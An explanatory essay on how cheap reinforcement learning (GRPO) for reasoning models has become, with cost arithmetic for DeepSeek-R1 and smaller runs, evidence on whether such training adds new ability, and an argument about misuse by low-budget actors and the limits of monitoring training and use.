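# Cheap Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Models: Access, Misuse and Monitoring

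## The argument and the terms it uses

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, made these models familiar. Developers train them to reason mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the results, and each round of adjustment makes successful attempts more likely. This stage can cost far less than training the language model it starts from. For R1, DeepSeek reported a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars for this stage and millions for the underlying model.

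Some researchers conclude from that price that capable models are becoming affordable to people who would misuse them, and that this could happen without companies or governments noticing. Their conclusion depends on claims about prices, criminals, and what companies and governments can observe, and evidence about prices does not settle what criminals can do.

### From base model to reasoning model

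Language models take in and produce text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the first and usually the most expensive stage, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of text, often trillions of tokens. The resulting base model can continue almost any document and has learned a good deal of mathematics, code and general knowledge, but it has not yet been trained to answer questions well. All later training, whether fine-tuning on example answers or reinforcement learning, is called post-training.

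The kind of reinforcement learning at issue is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). "Verifiable" means that an automatic check can settle whether a result is right: the number matches, or the program passes its tests. Much of this work uses an algorithm that DeepSeek published in 2024, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), or a close relative. For each problem the current model generates a group of complete attempts, or rollouts. The checker gives each rollout a reward $r_i$, in the simplest case 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the algorithm then scores the rollout against its own group:

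$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean reward and $\sigma_r$ its standard deviation. Training raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive score and lowers it for the rest. A cap on the size of each update keeps training stable, usually together with a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

If one of four rollouts succeeds, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the success scores 1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that already gets some answers right.

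GRPO also omits the second network that older methods train to estimate how well an attempt is going, which saves memory and so suits small budgets. In *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*, Ghosh, Bhargava and colleagues (2026) used it to train three existing models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a single server with eight A100 processors. After training on school mathematics problems, the models beat their starting versions in 58 of 72 comparisons on other mathematics tests. After training on multiple-choice science questions, they did so in only 28 of 72. On thirty problems from AIME 2026, a hard American school contest, the smallest model rose from 1.3% to 6.2%. It had already been through distillation, which is training on the outputs of a stronger model, in this case R1. A 7-billion-parameter chat model without that preparation started at zero and reached 0.3% at best.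 Thirty problems is a small sample, but the result is what we would expect from the arithmetic above.

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training. The starting model is usually open-weight, which means that anyone can download, run and modify its weights. Once copies are out, the developer cannot recall them. The leading American laboratories keep the weights of their best models on their own servers and sell access to these closed models. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an interval called the capability lag.

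### What "cheap" can mean

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. A common estimate for pretraining is six FLOP per parameter per token, so a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP. Compute is usually priced by the GPU-hour, which is one graphics processor running for one hour. An A100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in an hour, so the example would take about 187,000 GPU-hours and cost about $370,000 at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. A server with eight of these processors would cost $384 a day and take more than two and a half years to finish the training.

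These units are hard to convert into one another for reinforcement learning. Training spends much of its time generating rollouts one token at a time, when processors do much less arithmetic per hour than in pretraining, so a FLOP count can understate the stage's cost. Dollar figures often cover only the final run, leaving out failed runs and salaries, and a figure for post-training leaves out the cost of the base model.

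The claim that reasoning models are cheap can mean three things: that someone with little money could build one from scratch, including pretraining; that they could improve an existing model; or only that the finished model costs little to run. People constantly switch between these meanings, and nearly all the recent technical evidence is about improving an existing model.

In *Single-Rollout Hidden-State Dynamics for Training-Free RLVR Data Selection*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2026) used their selection method to pick about ten medical exam questions from a pool of 10,200. They then trained a released 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on those questions, and its accuracy on the exam rose from 32.9% to 50.4%. Training on the whole pool gave 52.2%. Training on ten questions chosen at random gave 45.3%, so most of the gain did not depend on the selection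 method.

Ten questions contain very little medical knowledge, so most of what improved must have been in the model already. Some of the improvement may just be better formatting. In one of Ghosh and colleagues' examples, a model correctly worked out an answer of $18 but ended with a garbled figure that the checker read as 1, and training fixed the garbling.

The hardware in such experiments is modest by industry standards. *Beyond Entropy* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used four H200 processors for a model of 7 billion parameters, and *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 16 to 32 H800s for one of 8 billion. Both started with Qwen models that Alibaba had paid to pretrain. These figures don't show the cost of building a model from scratch, and models of this size are far from the frontier.

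Running costs are a separate matter, and they are higher for reasoning models because every intermediate step is more text to generate. In *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to write shorter chains. Across five mathematics benchmarks, its average answer fell from 10,178 tokens to 2,186, while accuracy went from 59.0% to 59.9%. The model can now produce between four and five answers with the tokens it previously used for one. Training also took about 30% of the time that a rival reinforcement learning method needed, but that is a separate saving and matters to different people. The running cost may decide whether sending a million fraudulent messages is profitable, but it hardly matters to someone with one hard problem to solve.

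### Where researchers voice the worry

Many machine-learning papers include a short statement on the work's consequences. NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, first required these statements in 2020. A year later it dropped the requirement and instead encouraged authors to discuss consequences and gave them a checklist, as *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) recounts. The worry about cheap training appears mostly in these statements, in a sentence or two.

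Wu and colleagues write that "lowering the cost of adapting reasoning models may reduce barriers to misuse." *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks* (2026) describes a way to combine 300 automatically checkable tasks into an almost unlimited supply, and warns that others could adapt the method to make training data for malicious purposes. The checklist in *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026) answers "No" to the question about broader impacts, then criticizes the paper itself for leaving out the risk that efficient reasoning models make deceptive content cheaper to produce.

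Calls for monitoring also appear, though mostly in other papers. Feng and colleagues recommend "standard safety evaluations, misuse monitoring, and domain-specific access controls" for sensitive settings, and Li and colleagues recommend "standard model-safety evaluation, misuse monitoring, and domain-specific risk assessment". Neither team says who should do the monitoring or what they should look at. Both worry about stronger reasoning and don't mention lower cost as a danger. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) also focuses on stronger reasoning but describes more concrete harms, including malicious scripts and partly automated cyberattacks. Wu and colleagues do worry about low cost, but they ask for safety evaluation, bias audits and expert review and don't mention monitoring. None of these statements connects low cost to a need for monitoring, so readers have to combine them to get the full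 argument.

The statements probably share the same wording because the NeurIPS checklist guidelines, which *Train at Moving Edge* (2026) reproduces, offer "mechanisms for monitoring misuse" as an example of a mitigation. The same list includes "improving the efficiency and accessibility of ML", which Wu and colleagues fear could help the wrong people. NeurIPS (2022) also told authors that they need not warn that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could lead to faster deepfakes. The statements are fair evidence that people who build these methods have the worry in mind, but they give little support for the worry itself, because the papers cite no case of misuse and measure none.

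Zhao and colleagues disagree. They accept that their method may lower the "resource barrier" to reasoning models, but they argue that it adds no capability beyond efficiency and therefore no additional risk. That doesn't follow if some people inclined to misuse such a model couldn't previously afford one. They do have a point about their own experiment, which began with a reasoning model that anyone could download.

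### The argument in five premises

Put together, the argument goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning for reasoning is cheap.
2. Its other inputs, such as a capable starting model, checkable tasks and working software, are obtainable.
3. So more actors can have strong reasoning models.
4. Some of these actors can do serious harm with them.
5. Present monitoring depends on large training runs and hosted services, which such actors avoid.

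Conclusion: new monitoring or new controls are needed.

The step to premise 3 is not automatic. Lower cost widens access only for people who were kept out by cost, and "strong" has to mean strong enough for the harm in question. A few more points on a mathematics test do not show that a model is that strong. Premise 4 implicitly concerns only the harm that someone can do with the retrained model beyond what they could do with the unmodified download or an ordinary paid chatbot.

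Premise 5 is partly a claim about how criminals behave. They could avoid hosted services, but many criminals are lazy, and a hosted model is better and more convenient than a home-made one. How many criminals avoid hosted services is an empirical question.

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion also requires that some measure could reach these actors at a tolerable cost. If no such measure exists, the premises are a reason to spend the money on defences against the harm instead.

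### Watching training and watching use

"Monitoring" in premise 5 covers two very different activities. One is watching who trains models. A government or cloud company can track who rents processors, how many and for how long, or a law can require developers to report any run that uses more than a set amount of training compute, called a compute threshold. This works best on enormous runs, which need data centres that are hard to hide. A job on eight processors looks like many ordinary jobs.

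The other activity is watching what people use a model for. A company that hosts a model can scan requests and answers, and it can close accounts. It can also control access in advance, for example with a know-your-customer check, which establishes who the customer is and sometimes what they want the service for. The company can take these steps however the model was trained, but only if people use the model through its service. It can't take them when someone runs an open-weight model on a private machine. Commercial fine-tuning services are a mixed case, because the provider can see the customer and the training data, and often also hosts the finished model.

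Monitoring training cannot substitute for monitoring use, or vice versa. Perfect records of every training run would not reveal a fraudster who uses an unmodified hosted chatbot, and someone running a model at home would escape even perfect scanning of hosted chatbots. The recommendations from Feng and colleagues and Li and colleagues concern deployment, so they presumably mean monitoring use, a task that would naturally fall to whoever deploys the model. But someone who trains a model in order to misuse it also deploys it, and will not report their own misuse.

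## What reinforcement learning for reasoning costs

Published prices for turning an existing language model into a reasoning model range from under $5 to more than $500,000. The prices vary this much because training runs differ enormously in the size of the model and in how many attempts it makes during training.

### One round of GRPO

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives most of DeepSeek's settings, so we can follow a single round of GRPO for R1-Zero. DeepSeek made R1-Zero before R1 by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base.

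1. The training program draws 512 questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and coding.
2. The current model writes 16 attempts at each question, 8,192 in all. An attempt could run to 32,768 tokens for most of the training and to 65,536 near the end.
3. Simple rules score each attempt. They compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against tests, and they give equal weight to whether the attempt follows the required format.
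4. The program normalizes the rewards within each group of 16.
5. It splits the 8,192 attempts into 16 batches of 512 and adjusts the model once per batch. The next round starts from the adjusted model.

The normalizing step uses the formula from the previous section, $A_i = (r_i - \bar{r})/\sigma_r$. When every reward is 0 or 1 and a fraction $p$ of the group is right, the formula reduces to

$$A_{\text{right}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

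If two attempts out of 16 are right, each right one scores 2.65 and each wrong one −0.38. If 14 are right, each right one scores 0.38 and each wrong one −2.65. A right answer to a hard question therefore affects the model's training about seven times as strongly as a right answer to an easy one.

In the last step the program adjusts the model to increase the average, over all attempts, of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$$

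Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The clip caps the reward for making a good attempt more likely, so there is no further gain once the attempt is $1+\epsilon$ times as likely as before. A tight cap discards useful adjustments, while a loose one risks instability. DeepSeek used a very loose cap in R1's first reinforcement learning stage, setting $\epsilon$ to 10. The last term penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model, but DeepSeek gave it a weight of only 0.001 and replaced the copy every 400 updates, so the model could still change a lot.

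R1-Zero went through 10,400 updates, which makes 650 rounds and about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

### What GRPO saves and what it doesn't

GRPO simplifies an older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which uses a second network called a value model to predict what reward an unfinished attempt will get once it is complete. GRPO omits the value model and uses the group's average reward instead.

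The value model is usually about as large as the model being trained. *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) lists what standard training keeps in memory for a 7-billion-parameter model: 14 GiB of weights for generating attempts, another 14 GiB for training, 28 GiB for a more precise copy of the training weights, and 57 GiB for the optimizer's running averages. The total is 113 GiB. A value model of the same size would need all of this except the weights for generating attempts, or about 99 GiB more, which is more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold.

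Value models are also hard to train for this purpose. A reasoning model often revises its reasoning halfway through an attempt, so the first half predicts the result poorly. Guo and colleagues compared PPO and GRPO on a 16-billion-parameter model in their supplement. With its usual settings, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO, but it nearly caught up after careful tuning. Part of GRPO's saving therefore comes from avoiding those tuning runs.

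GRPO does not reduce the time spent generating attempts, which is most of the training time. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports timings for two models trained to reason in Cantonese. Generation took 81% of the time in a typical step for the 8-billion-parameter model and 87% for the 30-billion-parameter one. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the clock time.

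*INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bottleneck. A conventional system waits for the slowest attempt in a batch before training on any of them, so more and more of its capacity sits idle as the other attempts finish. The paper's system starts a new attempt as soon as a group finishes and loads the newest weights while other attempts are still running. It discards any attempt generated by too many versions of the model.

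### DeepSeek-R1's bill

According to DeepSeek's cost table in the same supplement, training R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800 GPUs, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same GPUs. Creating the example answers for fine-tuning took another 5,000 GPU-hours.

$$512 \times 198 \;+\; 512 \times 80 \;+\; 5{,}000 \;\approx\; 147{,}000 \text{ GPU-hours}$$

At an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total cost is $294,000, made up of $202,000 for R1-Zero, $82,000 for R1 and $10,000 for the examples. The total would be about $220,000 at $1.50 per GPU-hour and about $441,000 at $3.

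A Reuters report carried by CTV News gives R1's cost as $294,000 and its training time as 80 hours on 512 processors. Both figures come from DeepSeek, but the 80 hours account for only $82,000 of the $294,000. Most of the total was spent on R1-Zero. That spending belongs in R1's cost, as the research group Epoch AI points out, because R1's training began with examples that came partly from R1-Zero.

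According to the same Reuters report, American companies and officials have questioned DeepSeek's statements about its costs and hardware. Officials said that DeepSeek had large volumes of the more powerful H100, and Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That dispute is about which chips DeepSeek owns. Judging by the arithmetic, the $294,000 price seems plausible and, if anything, high for the amount of computation involved.

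### Epoch AI's estimate, redone

Epoch AI estimated the cost shortly after R1's release in January 2025, before DeepSeek had published any figure. With one update per batch of attempts, its formula for the R1-Zero stage comes down to

$$C = 8 \times N \times B \times G \times L \times P$$

$N$ is the number of updates, $B$ the questions per update, $G$ the attempts per question and $L$ the average length of an attempt in tokens. $P$ is 37 billion because DeepSeek-V3 uses only that many of its 671 billion parameters on any one token. The 8 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. Generating the text takes four, twice the usual figure because V3's attention mechanism needs more compute, and the adjustment takes the other four.

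Epoch AI took $N$ = 8,000 and $L$ = 4,000 from charts in DeepSeek's first paper on R1. That paper did not give $B$ and $G$, so Epoch AI used $B$ = 1,024 and $G$ = 64 from earlier DeepSeek work and called this the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. It estimated a total of 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP. To convert this to a cost, it assumed that the GPUs ran about as efficiently as in V3's pretraining, at roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per GPU-hour, and got about $1 million.

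The later article in *Nature* gives 32 questions and 16 attempts per update. It doesn't state the average length of an attempt, so the second column below still uses Epoch AI's figure of 4,000 tokens.

| R1-Zero stage | Epoch AI's assumptions | Published settings |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Attempts per update | 1,024 × 64 = 65,536 | 32 × 16 = 512 |
| Tokens generated | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
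| Training compute | 6.2 × 10²³ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| GPU-hours at pretraining efficiency | about 500,000 | about 5,100 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | about $1 million | about $10,000 |

But DeepSeek reported 101,000 GPU-hours for this stage, not 5,100. So Epoch AI overestimated the computation about a hundredfold and the efficiency of the processors about twentyfold. The two errors largely cancelled out, leaving the estimate five times too high for R1-Zero and a little over three times too high for the total cost.

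Longer attempts would explain some of the difference. If they averaged 8,000 tokens and the compute used for attention grew in proportion, the calculation would give about 13,000 GPU-hours, still only an eighth of the reported number. At an average of 4,000 tokens, the processors would have been doing about 1% of the arithmetic they are capable of, compared with 23% in V3's pretraining. Epoch AI had considered a figure of around 5% and thought it unrealistic.

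The most likely reason is the wait for long attempts to finish. With 650 rounds in 198 hours, each round averaged about 18 minutes. DeepSeek's public service produced around 50 tokens per second for each user at the time. At that speed, a single attempt of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, no matter how many processors are available. This is only a rough estimate, because DeepSeek used a faster decoding method to finish the longest attempts sooner. Its system also moved models in and out of the processors' memory between phases of every round, which took time without doing useful arithmetic.

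Epoch AI has since lowered its assumption about the efficiency of reinforcement learning. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) puts it at 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. R1-Zero would be at the bottom of the appendix's range. On these numbers, R1-Zero used about 0.2% as many FLOP as V3's pretraining but about 4% as many GPU-hours. Legal thresholds are based on FLOP counts, which therefore miss most of the cost of this kind of training.

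### Cheap runs of 2025 and 2026

R1 is very large, and most of the cheap runs use models with less than a hundredth of its parameters. Dang and Ngo (2025) trained the Open-RS models in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Small LLMs*. In *Tiny Model, Big Logic*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained VibeThinker-1.5B at the Chinese social media company Weibo and compared its cost with that of other runs. The table also includes INTELLECT-3, from the American company Prime Intellect, and two models from Chung and Du. Scores are percentages of problems solved. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, and MATH-500 has 500 contest problems, most of them easier than AIME's.

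| Model and year | Starting model | Hardware | Cost | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3, 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 4 A40s for 24 hours | $42 | AIME 2024: 46.7 | Dang and Ngo |
| DeepScaleR, 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3,800 A100-hours | $4,500 | AIME 2024: 43.1 | Xu and colleagues |
| VibeThinker-1.5B, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 3,900 H800-hours | $7,800 | AIME 2024: 80.3 | Xu and colleagues |
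| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671B | 147,000 H800-hours | $294,000 | AIME 2024: 79.8 | Guo and colleagues |
| MiniMax-M1, 2025 | MiniMax model, 456B | 258,000 H800-hours | $535,000 | AIME 2024: 83.3 | Xu and colleagues |
| INTELLECT-3, 2025 | GLM-4.5-Air-Base, 106B | 512 H200s over two months | not published | AIME 2024: 90.8 | Senghaas and colleagues |
| PocketRL-7B, 2026 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1 RTX 5090, under 8 hours | $4.71 | MATH-500: 79.9 | Chung and Du |
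| PocketRL, 27B, 2026 | Qwen3.8-27B | 4 RTX 5090s | about $24 per 100 updates | MATH-500: 94.3 | Chung and Du |

The $42 result is real, but it makes the training look cheaper and more effective than it was. Dang and Ngo ran three experiments, and $42 was the cost of one. The 46.7% score means 14 problems out of 30, and the models from the other two experiments each solved nine. Accuracy also fell after 150 to 200 updates, and garbled and non-English text began to appear, so Dang and Ngo kept versions from update 50 or 100, near the peak of the test curves. Averaged over five mathematics tests, Open-RS3 scored 56.3%, compared with 57.0% for DeepScaleR and 48.9% for the starting model. That is still a good return on $42, but the starting model had already learned to reason from R1's outputs.

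Even basic facts about these runs are uncertain. Xu and colleagues put DeepScaleR at 3,800 GPU-hours and $4,500, while Dang and Ngo put it at 1,920 GPU-hours (eight A100s for 240 hours) and $3,629. The prices look similar only because the two teams assumed different hourly rental prices for GPUs.

VibeThinker is the more impressive of the 2025 results. Its starting model solved 6.7% of AIME 2024. After training that cost $7,800, less than 3% of R1's cost, it scored slightly higher than R1 on that test and on two 2025 math contests, and it could also write decent code. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 46.7%, compared with 71.5% for R1. Xu and colleagues suspect that a model this small can't hold enough general knowledge.

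INTELLECT-3 had the best AIME score of 2025 in the table, but it was expensive. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and several comparison runs together took two months on 512 H200s, according to Prime Intellect's launch announcement, *INTELLECT-3*. If the cluster was busy throughout, that is about 750,000 GPU-hours, or $1.5 million at $2 per GPU-hour. This figure includes some of the experiments, which makes it more realistic than the others but not strictly comparable with them.

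Reinforcement learning on small models became much cheaper in 2026. PocketRL, a set of training programs by Chung and Du, cuts the 113 GiB mentioned above to 18 GiB, so a 7-billion-parameter model fits on one RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card that rents for around 65 cents an hour. It compresses each update by keeping only the directions in which the layer's inputs vary most. This preserves about 45% of the update's squared size, compared with about 7% for randomly chosen directions at the same level of compression. PocketRL also keeps the weights at low precision and saves the rounding error in half a byte per weight, so that small changes add up instead of vanishing. Without the saved rounding errors, a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 dropped from 69% to 61%.

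PocketRL-7B did about as well as other released models trained from the same starting point, the cheapest of which cost $54 to train. Reinforcement learning is cheap even without PocketRL. With the next cheapest programs, 100 updates cost $6.42 for a model with 7 billion parameters and $103 for one with 27 billion.

These runs are cheap partly because they are short. In the price comparison, 100 updates meant 12,800 attempts of at most 3,000 tokens each. R1-Zero made over 400 times as many attempts, which could be up to twenty times as long. A hundred updates still raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on MATH-500 from 80.9% to 94.3%. But that model scored higher before any of this training than PocketRL-7B did after it, because of work Alibaba had already paid for.

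Reinforcement learning may not be necessary for gains like these. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had the starting model generate a few hundred attempts once, before training. They then trained it to favour the choices that led to right answers, but only at the points where its predictions had been uncertain. The resulting models matched or beat models trained with full reinforcement learning on six mathematics tests. Training took minutes on a single processor and cut the cost about a thousandfold, because it skipped the repeated generation that takes up most of an ordinary run. Like GRPO, the method needs a starting model that already gets some answers right. The next section discusses whether either kind of training adds new ability.

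### What the prices leave out

The largest omission from R1's $294,000 reinforcement learning bill is the base model. Epoch AI puts DeepSeek-V3's pretraining at about 2.66 million GPU-hours, or $5.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, which is 18 times that bill. Reuters reported the $294,000 alongside a remark from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training foundation models had cost "much more" than $100 million, but he was talking about a stage that the $294,000 doesn't cover. Leaving out the $5.3 million is fair for someone who can download V3 for free, but not for a government asking what it would take to produce such a model independently.

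Reported costs also tend to leave out failed and preparatory runs. DeepSeek tested its methods on a smaller model, using A100s, before it trained R1, and the $294,000 doesn't cover that work. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (2026) prices two reinforcement learning runs for software agents at $76 and $108 and states that this excludes discarded development runs. *CantoneseLLM v2* is unusual in counting failures. Its main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours, and failed attempts raised the total by 46% to 2,472.

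These figures exclude salaries. For the cheapest runs, salaries would be by far the largest cost, since a day of an engineer's time costs more than $42.

At companies that develop their own models, the hidden part is much larger. Denain and Wu compared spending on final training runs, which produce the released models, with all spending on computing for research and development. They used their earlier estimates for OpenAI. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they used documents the companies published before selling shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

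| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The percentages are rough, because Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of most final runs, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model that may have cost between $5 million and $51 million. It is still fairly safe to conclude that final runs were a minority of the spending at all three companies. MiniMax-M1's $535,000 was about 0.4% of what MiniMax spent on research computing in those twelve months.

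Multiplying the prices in the table of runs by five or ten on this basis would be wrong, because most of the hidden spending went on finding out what works, and later developers can read the results. Denain and Wu make the same point. They expect companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, so three companies are too few to settle the question. There is less doubt for small models, because the code for Open-RS, PocketRL and INTELLECT-3 has been released.

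Someone who copies one of these recipes pays for failed runs as well as the successful one. With a 7-billion-parameter model and PocketRL, ten failed attempts would cost less than $50. At R1's scale, one failure late in the R1-Zero stage would waste about $200,000 and more than a week on 512 linked processors. The first premise therefore holds for almost anyone training a small model, but for far fewer people at R1's scale.

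## What cheap training still depends on

A $5 training run uses a model, a set of problems and some code that other people have paid for. The buyer relies on them less if reinforcement learning can create ability that the starting model lacked, because a mediocre downloaded model and a rented graphics card may then be enough. If reinforcement learning mostly makes existing ability reliable, cheap training can only bring out what the starting model already manages occasionally.

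### Pass@1 and pass@k

Researchers study this with two scores. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. To estimate it, evaluators generate $n$ attempts per problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and average this over the problems:

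$$1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves one of them in 2% of its attempts and never solves the other. Its pass@1 is 1%. In 256 attempts, it has a 99.4% chance ($1-0.98^{256}$) of solving the easier problem at least once, so its pass@256 is about 50%. If training raises the success rate on the easier problem to 60% and does nothing for the other, pass@1 rises thirtyfold to 30%, but pass@256 stays at about 50% because the model still can't solve the second problem.

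Something close to this happens in practice. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

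The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 but barely changed pass@256. Further training raised accuracy a little more and made the model slightly less likely to solve a problem at least once in 256 attempts.

### Evidence that the ability was already there

Yue and colleagues made the same comparison for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and problems that include images. The trained models solved more problems when $k$ was small, but the base models overtook them as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

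The base model may have reached some correct answers by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the hardest problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for five of the six they could judge. The same pattern appeared in coding, where passing a full set of software tests by guessing is nearly impossible.

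*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result. It examines 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. Much of the gain from short training came from better formatting, though longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

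Akgül and colleagues developed a cheap substitute for reinforcement learning that trains a model only where it is uncertain. They based it on an experiment in which they had base models write answers and checked, at every token, what the trained version would have written next. The two disagreed at only 1 to 4% of positions. There, the trained model's choice was on average the base model's second choice, and it was almost always in the base model's top five.

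When Akgül and colleagues inserted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models disagreed, the base model reached exactly the trained model's accuracy. This is unsurprising, because the base model was then just writing the trained model's answer. A better test was to insert those choices only where the base model was uncertain. This matched the trained model's accuracy in one of four model pairs, came close in another and helped in the other two.

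Their training results are stronger evidence. They spent $25 training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model using 50 problems, with 20 attempts at each, and it then averaged 44.0% on six mathematics tests. A version trained with reinforcement learning, at an estimated cost of $103,000, averaged 43.6%.

Still, a small number of changed tokens doesn't prove that the base model already had the ability. In a 4,000-token answer, 2% is 80 choices. If the base model gave each of them a 30% chance, it would make all 80 about once in 10⁴² attempts. Its chance of solving the problem is higher, because many other chains of reasoning lead to the same answer, but 80 unlikely choices can still add up to something the base model would never do in practice.

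A base model can sometimes make up for missing training by sampling more answers to each problem. *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter base model with its trained version on MATH-500, using 24 settings for choosing tokens. With up to four attempts per problem, the base model did worse in all 24 settings. With eight attempts it matched or beat the trained model in two settings, and with 16 attempts it did so in 13. With more elaborate search methods, the base model could match the trained model at every budget tested. The budgets stopped at 16 attempts, so the experiment provides little evidence about problems that the base model almost never solves.

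A high pass@k is also useful in practice only if someone can tell which attempt is right. A user with software tests can take 16 attempts from an untrained model and keep the one that passes, but a user without such a check is left with 16 conflicting answers. So training that only improves reliability can still be very useful, especially to people who couldn't have recognized the right answer themselves.

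### Evidence of new ability

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that several well-known gains shrink or disappear when the base model gets as many attempts as the trained one. But it also describes work in which models reached solutions after prolonged training that sampling from the base model did not produce. The gains were largest where the base model had struggled.

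The clearest example is *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which turned an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles. The puzzles used a newly invented language, so no model could have seen the solutions during pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model made 128 attempts at each of 100 test puzzles and failed all 12,800 times, which puts its success rate below about one in 4,000.

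Ordinary GRPO made no progress because every attempt scored zero. Sun, Cao and colleagues therefore first gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed. This helped for about 100 steps, but progress then stalled with almost no complete solutions. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, and the success rate stayed under 1% for another 450 steps. It then rose sharply, and the final model solved essentially all the test puzzles.

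This is hard to describe as making an existing ability reliable, because the base model's chance of success, if it had any, was too small to be useful. However, the test puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles, and in the team's other experiments the trained models still did badly on problems that needed an unfamiliar kind of solution.

Reinforcement learning can also extend a method to larger problems. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), models learned to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers within 32 attempts, and about 40% of those with six.

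### When training adds something new

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the best explanation of why these experiments disagree. The researchers pretrained small models of 100 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic stories that take two to ten operations to solve, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. They then applied GRPO with problems of different difficulty.

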